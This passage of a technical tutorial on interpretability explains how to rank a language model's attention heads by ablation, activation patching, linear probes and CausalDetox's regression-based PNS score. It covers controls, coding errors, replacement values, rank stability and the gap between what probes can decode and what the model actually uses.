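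### Errors in the code and limits of the outcome measure

Some rankings fail because the code does not ablate a head at all, an error Huang found in existing code. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers. The layer joins these into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix. Ablating a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the result, each of which combined contributions from all 12 heads.

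The two versions' scores were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top fives had no heads in common. The faulty ranking looked normal because the code ran normally and the model's performance did change. Before each experiment, Huang now runs an automatic test to check that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's numbers and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged.

The outcome measure can also hide effects. Accuracy on the sums was 0%, so no ablation could lower it. On the copying task it was 99.5%, although the model typically gave the right word a probability of only about 0.44. An ablation that lowers the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats reduces that probability to about 0.29, but accuracy may not change, because the right word may still be the most probable one.

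A counted PNS records only whether the outcome changed, so it has the same limits. It also cannot exceed the rate of the behavior in the unmodified model. If the model writes toxic text on 2% of prompts, every head scores between 0 and 0.02, which makes the heads hard to tell apart. The engineer needs prompts that often produce the behavior, and should report a graded score next to PNS.

### Effects where the model decides nothing

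Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured what an ablation score looks like when there is no decision to explain. Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, read hospital discharge summaries together with a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasoned in writing, and named the codes that applied. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, and the first letter stands for a broad area of medicine. Choosing that letter is therefore a decision made at a single token. Saha Roy scored it by its margin,

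$$m = \ell_y - \log \sum_{c \neq y} e^{\ell_c}$$

where $\ell_y$ is the logit of the letter the model wrote and the sum covers the other possible letters. A margin of 0 means that the chosen letter is exactly as likely as all the others combined.

Saha Roy tested sets of heads in two ways. To measure necessity, he replaced each head's activations with their average over the same patient's text and recorded the share of the margin that disappeared. A share above 1 means the margin became negative. The other test, which he calls knock-in, is a form of activation patching. He copied the set's activations from the original run into a run on another patient's text, at a point where the model had chosen a different letter. His recovery score is the normalised sufficiency score with margins in place of logit differences. It is 0 if copying the set does nothing for the original letter, and 1 if it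 does as much as copying all 1,600 heads. The test is demanding because the model typically favoured a different letter by 8.7 nats on the other text.

To calibrate the scores, Saha Roy picked 20 random positions per case in ordinary prose, well away from any code. He chose a random letter at each position and measured every head's effect on it, as though it were a possible output of the model. He used a statistical correction that should keep false alarms to about 5% of the heads it flags. The procedure still flagged 309 heads as supporting the random letters and 282 as opposing them.

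These effects were too consistent to be sampling noise, but they had nothing to do with a diagnosis. Saha Roy explains that some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters in general, which shifts the margin of any letter at any position. The 16 largest effects at these empty positions averaged 0.16 nats, compared with 0.26 where the model was choosing a code's first letter. An engineer who looked only at the real decisions would have wrongly credited some heads with a part in the diagnosis.

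Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at the empty positions from its average effect at real decisions:

$$I_c = I - I_{null}$$

When he tested one half of the empty positions against the other half in this way, the number of discoveries fell from 591 to 0. That check is easy to pass because both halves contain the same general effects, so it does not show that the subtraction removes every general effect from real decisions. For example, a head that sharpens whatever preferences the model already has raises the margin of a letter the model favors and lowers the margin of a random letter, which the model usually disfavors. Subtracting the negative effect from the positive one would then inflate the head's score. The knock-in test guards better against such a head, because sharpening the preferences in another patient's text would strengthen the wrong letter.

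For the choice of first letter, the ranked sets gave these results:

| | Top 8 | Random 8 | Bottom 8 | Top 40 | Random 40 | Bottom 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of margin removed | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Recovery by knock-in | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |

The top heads were far more necessary than random ones, and copying them into another patient's text also transferred the decision. Removing the 40 lowest-ranked heads eliminated 0.89 of the margin, although each had scored as opposing the decision. Saha Roy attributes this to heads with large general effects. Ablation alone would make these 40 look important for the choice, but copying them into another text moved the model further from the original letter.

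The ten heads with the highest uncorrected scores kept their ranks after the subtraction, despite the 591 false discoveries. Further down the ranking, significance was a poor guide to how many heads to alter, because even after the subtraction 429 heads had a consistent positive effect on the choice of first letter and 546 had a consistent negative effect. Many of these effects were tiny. Six identical runs of the same token gave margins with a standard deviation of 0.046 nats, so Saha Roy treats any single measurement below about 0.14 nats as indistinguishable from zero.

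His work also contained a coding error like the one Huang found. He used gradients to estimate the heads' effects and decide which heads to ablate exactly, but the code cut off every path through later attention layers. Comparing the estimates with exact ablations on ten decisions was enough to show how poor they were. The correlation was only 0.36, and fixing the code raised it to 0.84.

### Random heads from the same layers

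A single random set can be a misleading control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied heads that attend to images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. Researchers often pick such heads with a score that measures how much each head attends to the part of the image a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag used each of 12 versions of this score to choose 100 heads, about 9% of the total. They compared each set with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

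To test necessity, they stopped the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They subtracted the fall on an unrelated image, which was close to zero. Two sets stood out, both of which Kadir and Sonntag had found by measuring attention from the words of requests such as "Find the truck". Blocking these sets lowered the probability by 0.116 and 0.126. The average for 250 matched random sets was about zero, and the two results were 17 and 19 standard deviations above it.

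The 100 heads that paid the most attention to images scored −0.002, no better than random. Sets chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt also failed. Blocking one of the successful sets only while the model processed the question and answer options had as much effect as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last token had no effect. Apparently, the model gets what it needs from the image while it processes the question, so a head can attend to the image afterwards without affecting the answer.

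Kadir and Sonntag also forced the heads to attend either to the part of the image with the right answer or to a part with a wrong one. They scored each set of heads by the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two cases. None of the 12 chosen sets clearly beat its random sets. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, even though they came from the same layers as the chosen heads. Two earlier papers had each compared their heads with a single random set, whose score could have fallen anywhere in a range like this. However, Kadir and Sonntag used a very strong intervention, and a small trial suggests that several of the chosen sets do beat random ones when the intervention is weaker.

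### Zero, average or something else

Because averaging keeps a head's constant contribution and zeroing removes it, the two methods can disagree about which head matters most.

In an invented example, "idiot" leads "official" by 1 point on a prompt. Head A adds 2 points to the lead on every prompt and another 0.2 on this one. Head B adds 1.5 points on this prompt and nothing on average.

| | Lead lost by zeroing | Lead lost by averaging |
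|---|---|---|
| **Head A** | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| **Head B** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Head A ranks first if the engineer zeroes the heads, and head B ranks first if the engineer replaces their outputs with averages. The choice also changes PNS, because zeroing either head removes the insult, so both would count as necessary and sufficient on this prompt, while only head B would if the engineer used averages.

Zeroing a head's output suits someone who wants to delete the head, while replacing it with an average suits someone who wants to know which heads respond to this prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zeros because averages barely distinguished between its groups of heads, and it treats a large effect only as evidence about removing the heads completely. Zeroing can also give later layers misleading input, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls spoofing. One way to measure spoofing is to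 compare zeroing with that paper's least harmful constant vector. If zeroing a head raises the model's loss by 0.40 and the constant vector raises it by 0.10, the other 0.30 is due to spoofing, because both replacements remove the same information.

The choice of replacement value matters more in some experiments than in others. When Gong and colleagues used single ablations to tell backup heads from others, their success rate was 60% with zeros, 75% with averages and about 70% with resampled activations. But when Li and Subramani ablated whole sets of components, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the damage from zeros and from averages. Ablating the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B also lowered performance on GSM8K by similar amounts, 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. An engineer cannot tell in advance whether the choice will matter, so it is worth trying both zeros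 and averages on at least the leading heads.

### Other prompts and other checkpoints

Saha Roy's rankings were stable when he changed only the patients. He split the patients into random halves 200 times and ranked the heads on each half. The two rankings typically shared at least seven of their top eight heads and 35 of their top 40. Changing the task's format had more effect. When he cut the list of codes from 5,651 to about 1,550, the top 40 for the first letter kept 31 of its heads, but the head that had ranked first dropped out of the top eight. Held-out prompts in the original format would not have revealed this.

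Rankings from separately trained models may have almost nothing in common. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with 1,024 heads to write steps of computer-checked proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one of the same design in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero, and ranked heads by their number of connections in the extracted circuit. On problems that both models solved, the top tens had an overlap of 0.67, or about eight shared heads.

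This agreement came mostly from how the code broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the code always listed tied heads in the same order, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. Sheng and Fu also ranked the heads with a gradient-based score that produced no ties at the cutoff. With that score, the overlap was 0.0059, compared with 0.0053 for random sets.

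A PNS calculated by counting over 100 prompts has only 101 possible values, so many of 1,024 heads must have tied scores.

Two separately trained models can have low overlap even if both rankings are correct, because training doesn't force a head with a given number to do the same job in both. Further training of an existing model changes the ranking less. Saha Roy trained SmolLM3-3B on Qwen's written reasoning in several ways, and 27 to 38 of the original top 40 heads stayed in the top 40 each time. An engineer should still repeat the ranking after such training, since up to a third of the list may have changed.

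### Controls for a PNS ranking

An engineer who ranks heads by counted PNS should choose them on one set of prompts and count their PNS again on another. Some of the new prompts should differ in topic and format, because a random split only tests whether the result was due to chance. If several heads tie at the cutoff, more prompts or a graded score can separate them.

The next comparison is with random heads from the same layers. The engineer should replace the whole chosen set at once, since other heads may compensate for the loss of one, and do the same with many random sets. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen one, the p-value is

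$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets of heads, the p-value cannot fall below 0.048. Testing 100 sets on 500 prompts takes 50,000 runs, about a tenth of the 512,000 needed to rank 1,024 heads.

An unrelated task needs its own yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model answers a geography question correctly, and the model must succeed often enough that its success rate has room to fall. A head that scores 0.30 for insults and 0.28 for geography probably has a general role rather than one specific to insults. The engineer should also repeat the count with at least two replacement values, such as the average activation and a resampled one, and be wary of heads that rank at the top with only one of them.

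Even a head that passes these tests may get its score by ruining the text. If replacing it turns an insult into gibberish, a toxicity classifier will probably call the result clean, and PNS will count a success. Perplexity on ordinary text is a cheap check for this. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. If replacing the chosen heads raises perplexity much more than replacing matched random heads, part of the chosen heads' PNS probably comes from general damage. Perplexity is an average, so a small rise can occur even when the damage is serious on a few prompts. The engineer should therefore also read some of the continuations that changed from toxic to clean.

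## Rankings from linear probes

An engineer who cannot run hundreds of thousands of ablations can instead rank attention heads by how well a linear probe predicts the behavior from each head's output. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) chose heads this way in *Inference-Time Intervention* and then steered them. Because the score is observational, a head that ranks high may have no effect on the model's output.

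### How Inference-Time Intervention chooses heads

Li and colleagues designed Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) to make models answer questions more truthfully. Their labels came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and several false answers. For LLaMA-7B, a model with 1,024 heads, the procedure is:

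1. Join each question to one of its answers, which gives 5,918 texts labeled true or false. Run the model on each text and record every head's vector $r_i$ at the last token.
2. Put four fifths of the texts in a training set and the rest in a validation set. For each head, fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the head's vector.
3. Rank the heads by their classifiers' accuracy on the validation texts and keep the top $K$.
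4. For each of these heads, take the direction from its average vector on false answers to its average on true ones. Add a multiple of this direction to the head's vector at every token the model generates.

The best head, in layer 14, had an accuracy of 83.3%, while many heads did little better than chance. Always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time, because false answers outnumber true ones by about 4.1 to 3.2. Li and colleagues tried a range of values and chose to steer 48 heads at a strength of 15 standard deviations. They tuned these settings on only 5% of the questions, or roughly 300 texts. An accuracy of 80% measured on 300 texts has a standard error of at least 2.3 percentage points, so the order of heads near the cutoff was partly due to chance.

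The main outcome was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and the share of truthful answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. For Vicuna, another such model, the score rose from 51.5% to 74.0%, but its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles its perplexity. In LLaMA-7B, ITI using 5% of the questions raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%. With worked examples in the prompt instead, the score was 49.5%, and with both it was 51.4%.

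In these experiments, the probes were used to choose the heads but not the steering directions. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along each probe's weight vector, it scored 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference of averages and 31.2% for a random direction. The direction that best separates true from false texts was therefore not the best one for changing the answers. Steering all 1,024 heads scored 35.4%, which was worse than steering only the top heads. This result supports steering few heads, but 48 heads chosen in some other way might have done as well.

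### What probe accuracy measures

Probe accuracy depends only on the activations and the labels. Setting a head's output matrix $W_O$ to zero stops everything the head computes from reaching the rest of the model, so the head's PNS becomes 0. The probe remains exactly as accurate as before, because the vector $r_i$ comes before the multiplication by $W_O$ and does not change.

Li and colleagues hoped to use steering to close a similar gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does. In LLaMA-7B, probes classified answers correctly about 40 percentage points more often than the model answered correctly. If the model often answers falsely while its heads encode the truth, a head that encodes the truth well may not have much influence on the answer.

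One reason is that later layers may not use the direction that the probe uses. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, and the first is 1 on toxic texts and −1 on clean ones. If every later layer multiplies the first number by zero, a probe on the head is always right, but changing that number doesn't affect the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a real case by tracing which internal features (learned patterns of activation) contribute to a toxicity probe and which contribute to the model's output. Ablating about 244 features that fed only the probe lowered its score by 0.53 but flipped none of the outputs. Ablating about 203 features that fed only the output flipped all of them and changed the probe's score by just 0.002. Some contrast was expected because the study had sorted the features by their contributions, but if the probe had tracked the model's own computation,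 few features would have fed only the probe or only the output.

A head may also hold a copy of information that the model gets from elsewhere. Once an early layer has written something into the running sum, many later heads can read it. In LLaMA-7B, a single probe on all 1,024 heads reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best head alone, so the other heads apparently added little. Probe accuracy doesn't distinguish the head that supplies the information from those that repeat it.

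Finally, the label may correlate with the topic or wording of the texts. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts about an election or cooking, a probe on a head that registered only the topic was right 80% of the time. We can add two more heads to this example. An "insult head" is active before 300 of the 500 toxic continuations and 50 of the 500 clean ones, and removing it makes 250 toxic continuations clean. An "unread head" is active before 450 of the toxic continuations and 50 of the clean ones, but nothing later in the model uses its output. These rates are the same for both topics.

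| | Probe accuracy, all 1,000 prompts | Probe accuracy, topics balanced | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unread head** | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| **Topic head** | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| **Insult head** | 75% | 75% | 0.25 |

The probes give the lowest rank to the only head that matters. The engineer can balance the topics by keeping 100 toxic and 100 clean cases from each. Probe accuracy on the topic head then drops to 50%, but the unread head still ranks first.

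A cue in the wording can affect the steering vector as well as the choice of heads. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions about social norms, with the letters A, B and C standing for taboo, normal and expected behavior. They chose heads by probe accuracy, computed the steering directions, and then gave the letters new meanings. In three models, steering favored the target answer's original letter more than its new one. In a fourth, steering did not favor the target answer even with the original letters. A related method that steers the whole running sum also favored the original letters on this dataset, but it favored the meaning on another set of social judgments.

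### When hundreds of heads score 100%

Probe accuracy cannot rank heads when the classification is too easy. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make models follow five simple instructions that were not in the prompt. They trained probes to distinguish questions that ended with an instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", from the same questions without one, using activations recorded just before the model began to answer. Any head whose activations reflect the extra sentence can separate the two groups.

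On each of the five tasks, more than half of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly. Cai and colleagues needed only 48, so the way the code broke ties determined which of these perfect heads were chosen. The table gives the number of perfect heads and the percentage of answers that followed the instruction. The comparison column gives the best result from four methods that add a vector to the whole running sum.

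| Instruction | Perfect heads | Unsteered | ITI | Best of four other methods | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 745 | 0 | 0 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| No commas | 705 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 95 |
| One sentence | 682 | 0 | 0.5 | 71 | 94 |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 650 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.5 |
| End with a question | 643 | 16 | 15.5 | 15 | 94 |

ITI had almost no effect on any of the five tasks. On the fixed-ending task, its success rate was 0.0% despite 650 perfect heads, but every steering method failed there, so the choice of heads may not have been the problem. The lowercase task is more informative because all four other methods succeeded on at least 82% of questions. Even this does not prove that 48 better heads existed, since the other methods change the whole running sum and ITI changes only part of what goes into it.

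A larger validation set would break many of the ties. A head whose true accuracy is 98% has a 45% chance of getting all 40 examples right, so some of the heads that scored 100% probably have a slightly lower true accuracy. But the new ranking would depend on small differences in how clearly each head's activations indicate that an instruction is present, which has little to do with writing in lowercase. Cai and colleagues suggest using harder examples without such cues, and choosing heads by the measured effect of intervening on them.

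ITI's results on their other tasks were mixed. It raised the share of correct decisions about whether to use a software tool from 38.7% to 44.8% in Gemma-2-9B, about as much as most of the other methods did. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy slightly, from 48.6% to 47.5%. *COMPASS* (2026) reports that steering the heads that best revealed whether an answer was correct lowered accuracy on the same benchmark much more, from 40.8% to 23.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B. *COMPASS* points out that one can compute a difference of averages for any head, whether or not its output affects what the model writes.

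### Probing and intervening on the same activations

Several studies have both probed and intervened on the same part of a model. They test the assumption behind ranking heads by probe accuracy, that a model depends on the information a probe can read. Most of them study layers, token positions or directions in the residual stream, so they do not test a ranking of heads.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer models, with one head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes on the running sum could estimate nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 on harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the depth probe used did not lower the model's accuracy. But blocking the second head's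 attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking its attention to a random position.

Sharma and colleagues intervened on the query and key vectors and found that the same directions helped determine where the head attended, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models ignore depth. A null result also needs checking, because an intervention can miss a direction's role by removing the direction in the wrong place.

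Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes cannot reliably decode the label from them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count up to ten objects. The model keeps a vector for each patch of the image and produces its answer from a separate summary vector. They chose a patch that showed the same object in two images, one with two objects and one with only that object, and copied the patch's vector from the first image into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could not reliably decode the count from those vectors. In the last layers, probes on the object patches were over 90% accurate, but copying the vectors had no effect on the answer.

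The summary vector showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively explain both results by the timing of attention. In the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the objects to the summary vector, so changes to the objects affect the answer and changes to the summary get overwritten. By the last layers, the transfer is over. A ranking by probe accuracy would place the object vectors high even though they no longer affect the answer.

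A probe can miss an important component because the component supplies only part of the answer. In the early layers, the vector for a patch mostly encodes whether that patch contains an object. Copying an object into an empty patch at these layers raises the count from 1 to 2, but the vector contains almost no information about the total. Similarly, an attention head might make a model more likely to produce an insult without carrying enough information to predict whether the insult will appear.

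Probes and interventions can agree in one model and disagree in another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on both text and images use image-related information when solving text-only problems. For each model, they computed the direction between the average activations for text and for images, then removed it from the running sum. One task was to decide whether a list of walking instructions leads back to the start, and the control task was to evaluate logical expressions.

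In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on the walking task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on the logical task by 5.6. A probe that used only the position along this direction separated the two tasks perfectly at that layer, so the two methods gave consistent results. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In the understanding pathway, the same kind of probe was 73% accurate, clearly better than probes on random directions, but removing the direction had no selective effect on the walking task. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing the direction had a larger selective effect than removing any of 100 random ones, but a probe along it was only 54% accurate, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

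Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected individual attention heads by ablation, not probing. He looked for heads that mattered for one kind of problem, such as arithmetic or comparing dates, in three models with 7–8 billion parameters. Probes on the top five heads then identified the kind of problem with 76–93% accuracy, so these heads were both important and readable. However, a readable direction did not give control over the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke found a direction in the running sum that separated problems with an addition step from those with a subtraction step. Adding it while the model solved one kind of problem never produced the answer to the other kind in 32 attempts each way, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as about 11%.

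### What control tasks and matched data can repair

A probe may do well by memorizing which words go with which label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The engineer gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Suppose probes on two heads both score 90% on the real task but 55% and 85% on the control task. The second probe may do little more than recognize individual words. However, a control task does not detect a probe's reliance on a topic cue. The random labels do not follow the topic, so a probe on a head that encodes only the topic would score at chance on the control task and keep its full advantage over chance on the real one.

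Matched data can expose topic and wording cues. Zhang and colleagues needed such data because their walking problems contain words like "left" and their logical ones contain words like "True". An unrestricted probe could therefore separate the tasks perfectly at every layer of Chameleon-7B, so it couldn't identify the layer that mattered. To remove this cue, they used only walking problems and trained probes to predict whether the endpoint lay ahead of or behind the start. Across ten models, accuracy was between 82.5% and 90.4%, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. In most models, this probe was most accurate at the earliest layer, so a simpler cue, such as how often the directions mention walking forward, may still have helped.

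Another option is to compare a probe with classifiers that use only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with 220 requests that had deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the sort of capability a request called for 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-only classifiers. The model's activations therefore contained information that these classifiers could not extract from the wording.

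Matching removes only the cues that the engineer thinks of, and some cues are inseparable from the label. For example, it would be hard to collect insults that contain no insulting words. Even with perfectly matched data, a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. In the invented example, the unread head keeps its 90% accuracy when the engineer balances the topics. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a probe could read the endpoint's direction from the model Emu3 with 90.4% accuracy, but Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the same walking problems correctly.

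### The case for probes

The main advantage of probes is that they need little compute, since one run of the model on each text is enough to record every head's vector. Fitting the classifiers adds little, because each has only about one weight per number in its head's vector. Li and colleagues report that ITI can find heads and directions with as few as 40 labeled examples.

Probes also do not need the contrasting prompt pairs that activation patching requires, which can be hard to write for a broad property such as truthfulness. A probe needs only labeled texts, which the model need not have written. This helps when the model rarely writes toxic text, because an existing dataset may contain thousands of toxic examples. However, the labels then describe the model's input rather than its output.

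For monitoring, it may not matter whether the model uses the information. An engineer who wants a warning before an AI agent runs a harmful command needs an accurate prediction, and a head with no effect on the command could provide it. Cai and colleagues cite researchers who detected harmful steps by coding agents from their internal activations. A monitor that relies on a topic cue may still fail when the topics change. For example, Kadir and colleagues' classifier recognized none of the 200 prompts that asked for a new field.

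Readability also matters for steering in a way that it doesn't for ablation. If a head's activations are much the same for toxic and clean text, the difference between its two averages is mostly noise, and steering along that difference would be little better than steering in a random direction. Such a head could still have a high PNS because the model depends on it to write any coherent text. An engineer might therefore look for heads whose activations differ clearly between the labels and which have a measured effect on the output.

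This suggests using probes to decide where to intervene first. Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with the layers where a probe along the chosen direction is informative. In Chameleon-7B, that would have narrowed the search to roughly the first half of the 32 layers, including the one where the intervention worked best. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, a study of image-recognition networks, found only a weak relationship between the units that probes identified and those that mattered when ablated. It suggests that probes are useful because these two groups of units partly overlap.

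Narrowing the search with probes can also discard heads that matter. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between a head's probe rank and the effect of removing it, so a short list of top-ranked heads would be risky in that setting. Ablating only the top 256 of 1,024 heads, on 500 prompts each, would take 128,000 runs instead of 512,000. Ablating a random 50 of the discarded heads on the same prompts would add 25,000 runs and give an estimate of how many important heads were discarded.

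## Estimating the probability from recorded activations

CausalDetox uses the same material as a probe, recorded activations and labels, but names its score after PNS. The formula comes from work on image recognition. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, wanted to find features of an image that really determine its label. (This is Yixin Wang, not Yian Wang, the first author of CausalDetox.)

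A network that learns to recognize dogs may rely on grass, because dogs often stand on grass in photographs. Adding grass to a picture of a cat doesn't make anyone call it a dog, so grass is not sufficient for the label. Wang and Jordan looked instead for features with a high probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). They had a fixed set of labeled images and could not ask people to label altered versions, so they had to estimate PNS from observational data.

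### From counterfactuals to observations

Wang and Jordan get from PNS to observational data in two steps. Let $X$ be the image, $Z$ a feature computed from it, and $Y$ the label. The first step replaces the counterfactual quantity with a difference between two interventional ones:

$$PNS \ \ge\ P(Y=y \mid do(Z=z)) - P(Y=y \mid do(Z\neq z))$$

This is the lower bound from the trial data in the earlier section, extended to features with more than two values. Here $do(Z \neq z)$ means giving the feature its other values in proportion to how often they occur. The bound equals PNS under monotonicity, but can otherwise be well below it. In one of Wang and Jordan's simulations, the label copies a yes-or-no feature but is flipped at random 20% of the time. The bound is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, but the true PNS is 0.8, because whenever the label isn't flipped, it would match the feature at either value.

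The second step replaces the interventions with comparisons between recorded cases. Wang and Jordan assume that the pixels vary together because of a common cause $C$, such as the design of the picture. Intervening on a feature means changing pixels while holding the design fixed. If we know $C$ for each image, we can compare images with the same $C$ but different values of the feature, then average over $C$:

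$$P(Y \mid do(Z=z)) = \int P(Y \mid Z=z,\, C)\; P(C)\, dC$$

The unread head from the previous section was active on 500 of 1,000 prompts. Of those 500, 450 led to toxic text, compared with 50 of the other 500, a difference of 0.80. Let $C$ be the topic. Among election prompts, 360 of the 370 with the head active led to toxic text, as did 40 of the 130 others. Among cooking prompts, 90 of the 130 with the head active did, as did 10 of the 370 others. The difference is about 0.67 for either topic, so adjusting for topic lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.67. The true PNS is 0, because nothing in the model uses the head's output. The head and the toxic text must have some other common cause, such as an earlier component that feeds both, and adjusting for topic does not remove its influence.

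### Three conditions

Wang and Jordan assume that the image determines the label and that no hidden factor affects both. They prove that the adjustment is correct under three conditions.

**Pinpointability** means that one can work out $C$ exactly from $X$. To check this, Wang and Jordan fit a factor model, in which a few hidden numbers generate many observed ones, and look at how uncertain the hidden numbers remain. In an example with five pixels, they accept a variance below 0.01 and describe the threshold as subjective. Using more hidden numbers usually fits the data better but makes them harder to determine.

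**Positivity** means that every value of the feature can occur with every value of $C$. The head that registers only a prompt's topic violates this condition if $C$ is the topic. It never registers cooking on an election prompt, so there are no prompts on the same topic with different feature values to compare.

**Observability** means that the inputs on which the feature depends can take every combination of values. Neighboring pixels often do not meet this condition. If two pixels always have the same brightness, we cannot learn from any amount of data which one affects the label. Wang and Jordan therefore consider only features that depend on a few inputs.

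Their procedure calculates the bound only if all three conditions hold, at least approximately. If a genuine feature and a spurious one are perfectly correlated, the procedure selects neither.

Wang and Jordan's method worked well on the problem they designed it for. One test used images of the digits 3 and 8, colored so that red usually meant one digit during training and the other during testing. Wang and Jordan also flipped a quarter of the labels, which limits accuracy to 75%. Their features gave close to that accuracy even when color and digit were strongly correlated in training, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell quickly. This is good evidence that the method avoids misleading features when it makes predictions, but the test did not measure how accurately the method estimates the PNS of any one feature.

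### The score for an attention head

Wang and colleagues apply the formula to a language model by treating the activations of all its heads as the observed inputs.

| | Wang and Jordan | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** $X$ | Pixels of an image | Activations of all heads |
| **Feature** $Z$ | A function of some pixels | One head's activation |
| **Common cause** $C$ | Design of the image | Topic, meaning and style of the text |
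| **Label** $Y$ | What annotators see in the image | Whether the text is toxic |

To estimate $C$, they train a variational autoencoder (VAE). This is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses each input into a few numbers while the other tries to reconstruct the input from them. Wang and colleagues use 32 numbers in every experiment. If a model has 1,024 heads and each outputs 128 numbers, the VAE compresses 131,072 numbers into 32. (One passage in their paper has the VAE read all the heads together, and another has it reconstruct $z_i$, their symbol for the output of a single head. The first version fits their purpose better, since $C$ is supposed to represent what the heads have in common.)

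They then fit a linear regression for each head, which predicts the label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) from the head's activation and the 32 numbers:

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} + \sum_{k=1}^{32} \gamma_k c_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of text $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $d$ numbers in the head's activation on that text, and $c_{ik}$ is the $k$-th of the 32 numbers that represent $C$. The regression fits the constant $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_j$ and $\gamma_k$. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the label that the regression does not predict, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors.

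The regression PNS score of the head, over $n$ texts, is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j}\beta_j (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)\Big)^2 + 2\Big(\sum_{j}\beta_j (z_{ij}-\bar z_j)\Big)\Big(\sum_{k}\gamma_k (c_{ik}-\bar c_k)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\bar z_j$ and $\bar c_k$ are averages over the texts. Wang and colleagues calculate this score for every head and steer the heads that score highest. No step requires changing an activation.

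### What raises the score

The formula is simpler than it looks. Let $S_i$ be the head's contribution to the prediction for text $i$, measured from its average, and let $T_i$ be the contribution of $C$, measured in the same way:

$$S_i = \sum_j \beta_j (z_{ij}-\bar z_j), \qquad T_i = \sum_k \gamma_k (c_{ik}-\bar c_k)$$

Adding up $S_i^2$ over the texts gives $n$ times the variance of $S$, and adding up $S_i T_i$ gives $n$ times the covariance of $S$ and $T$. Hence

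$$\text{score} = \frac{n}{2\sigma^2}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)\big]$$

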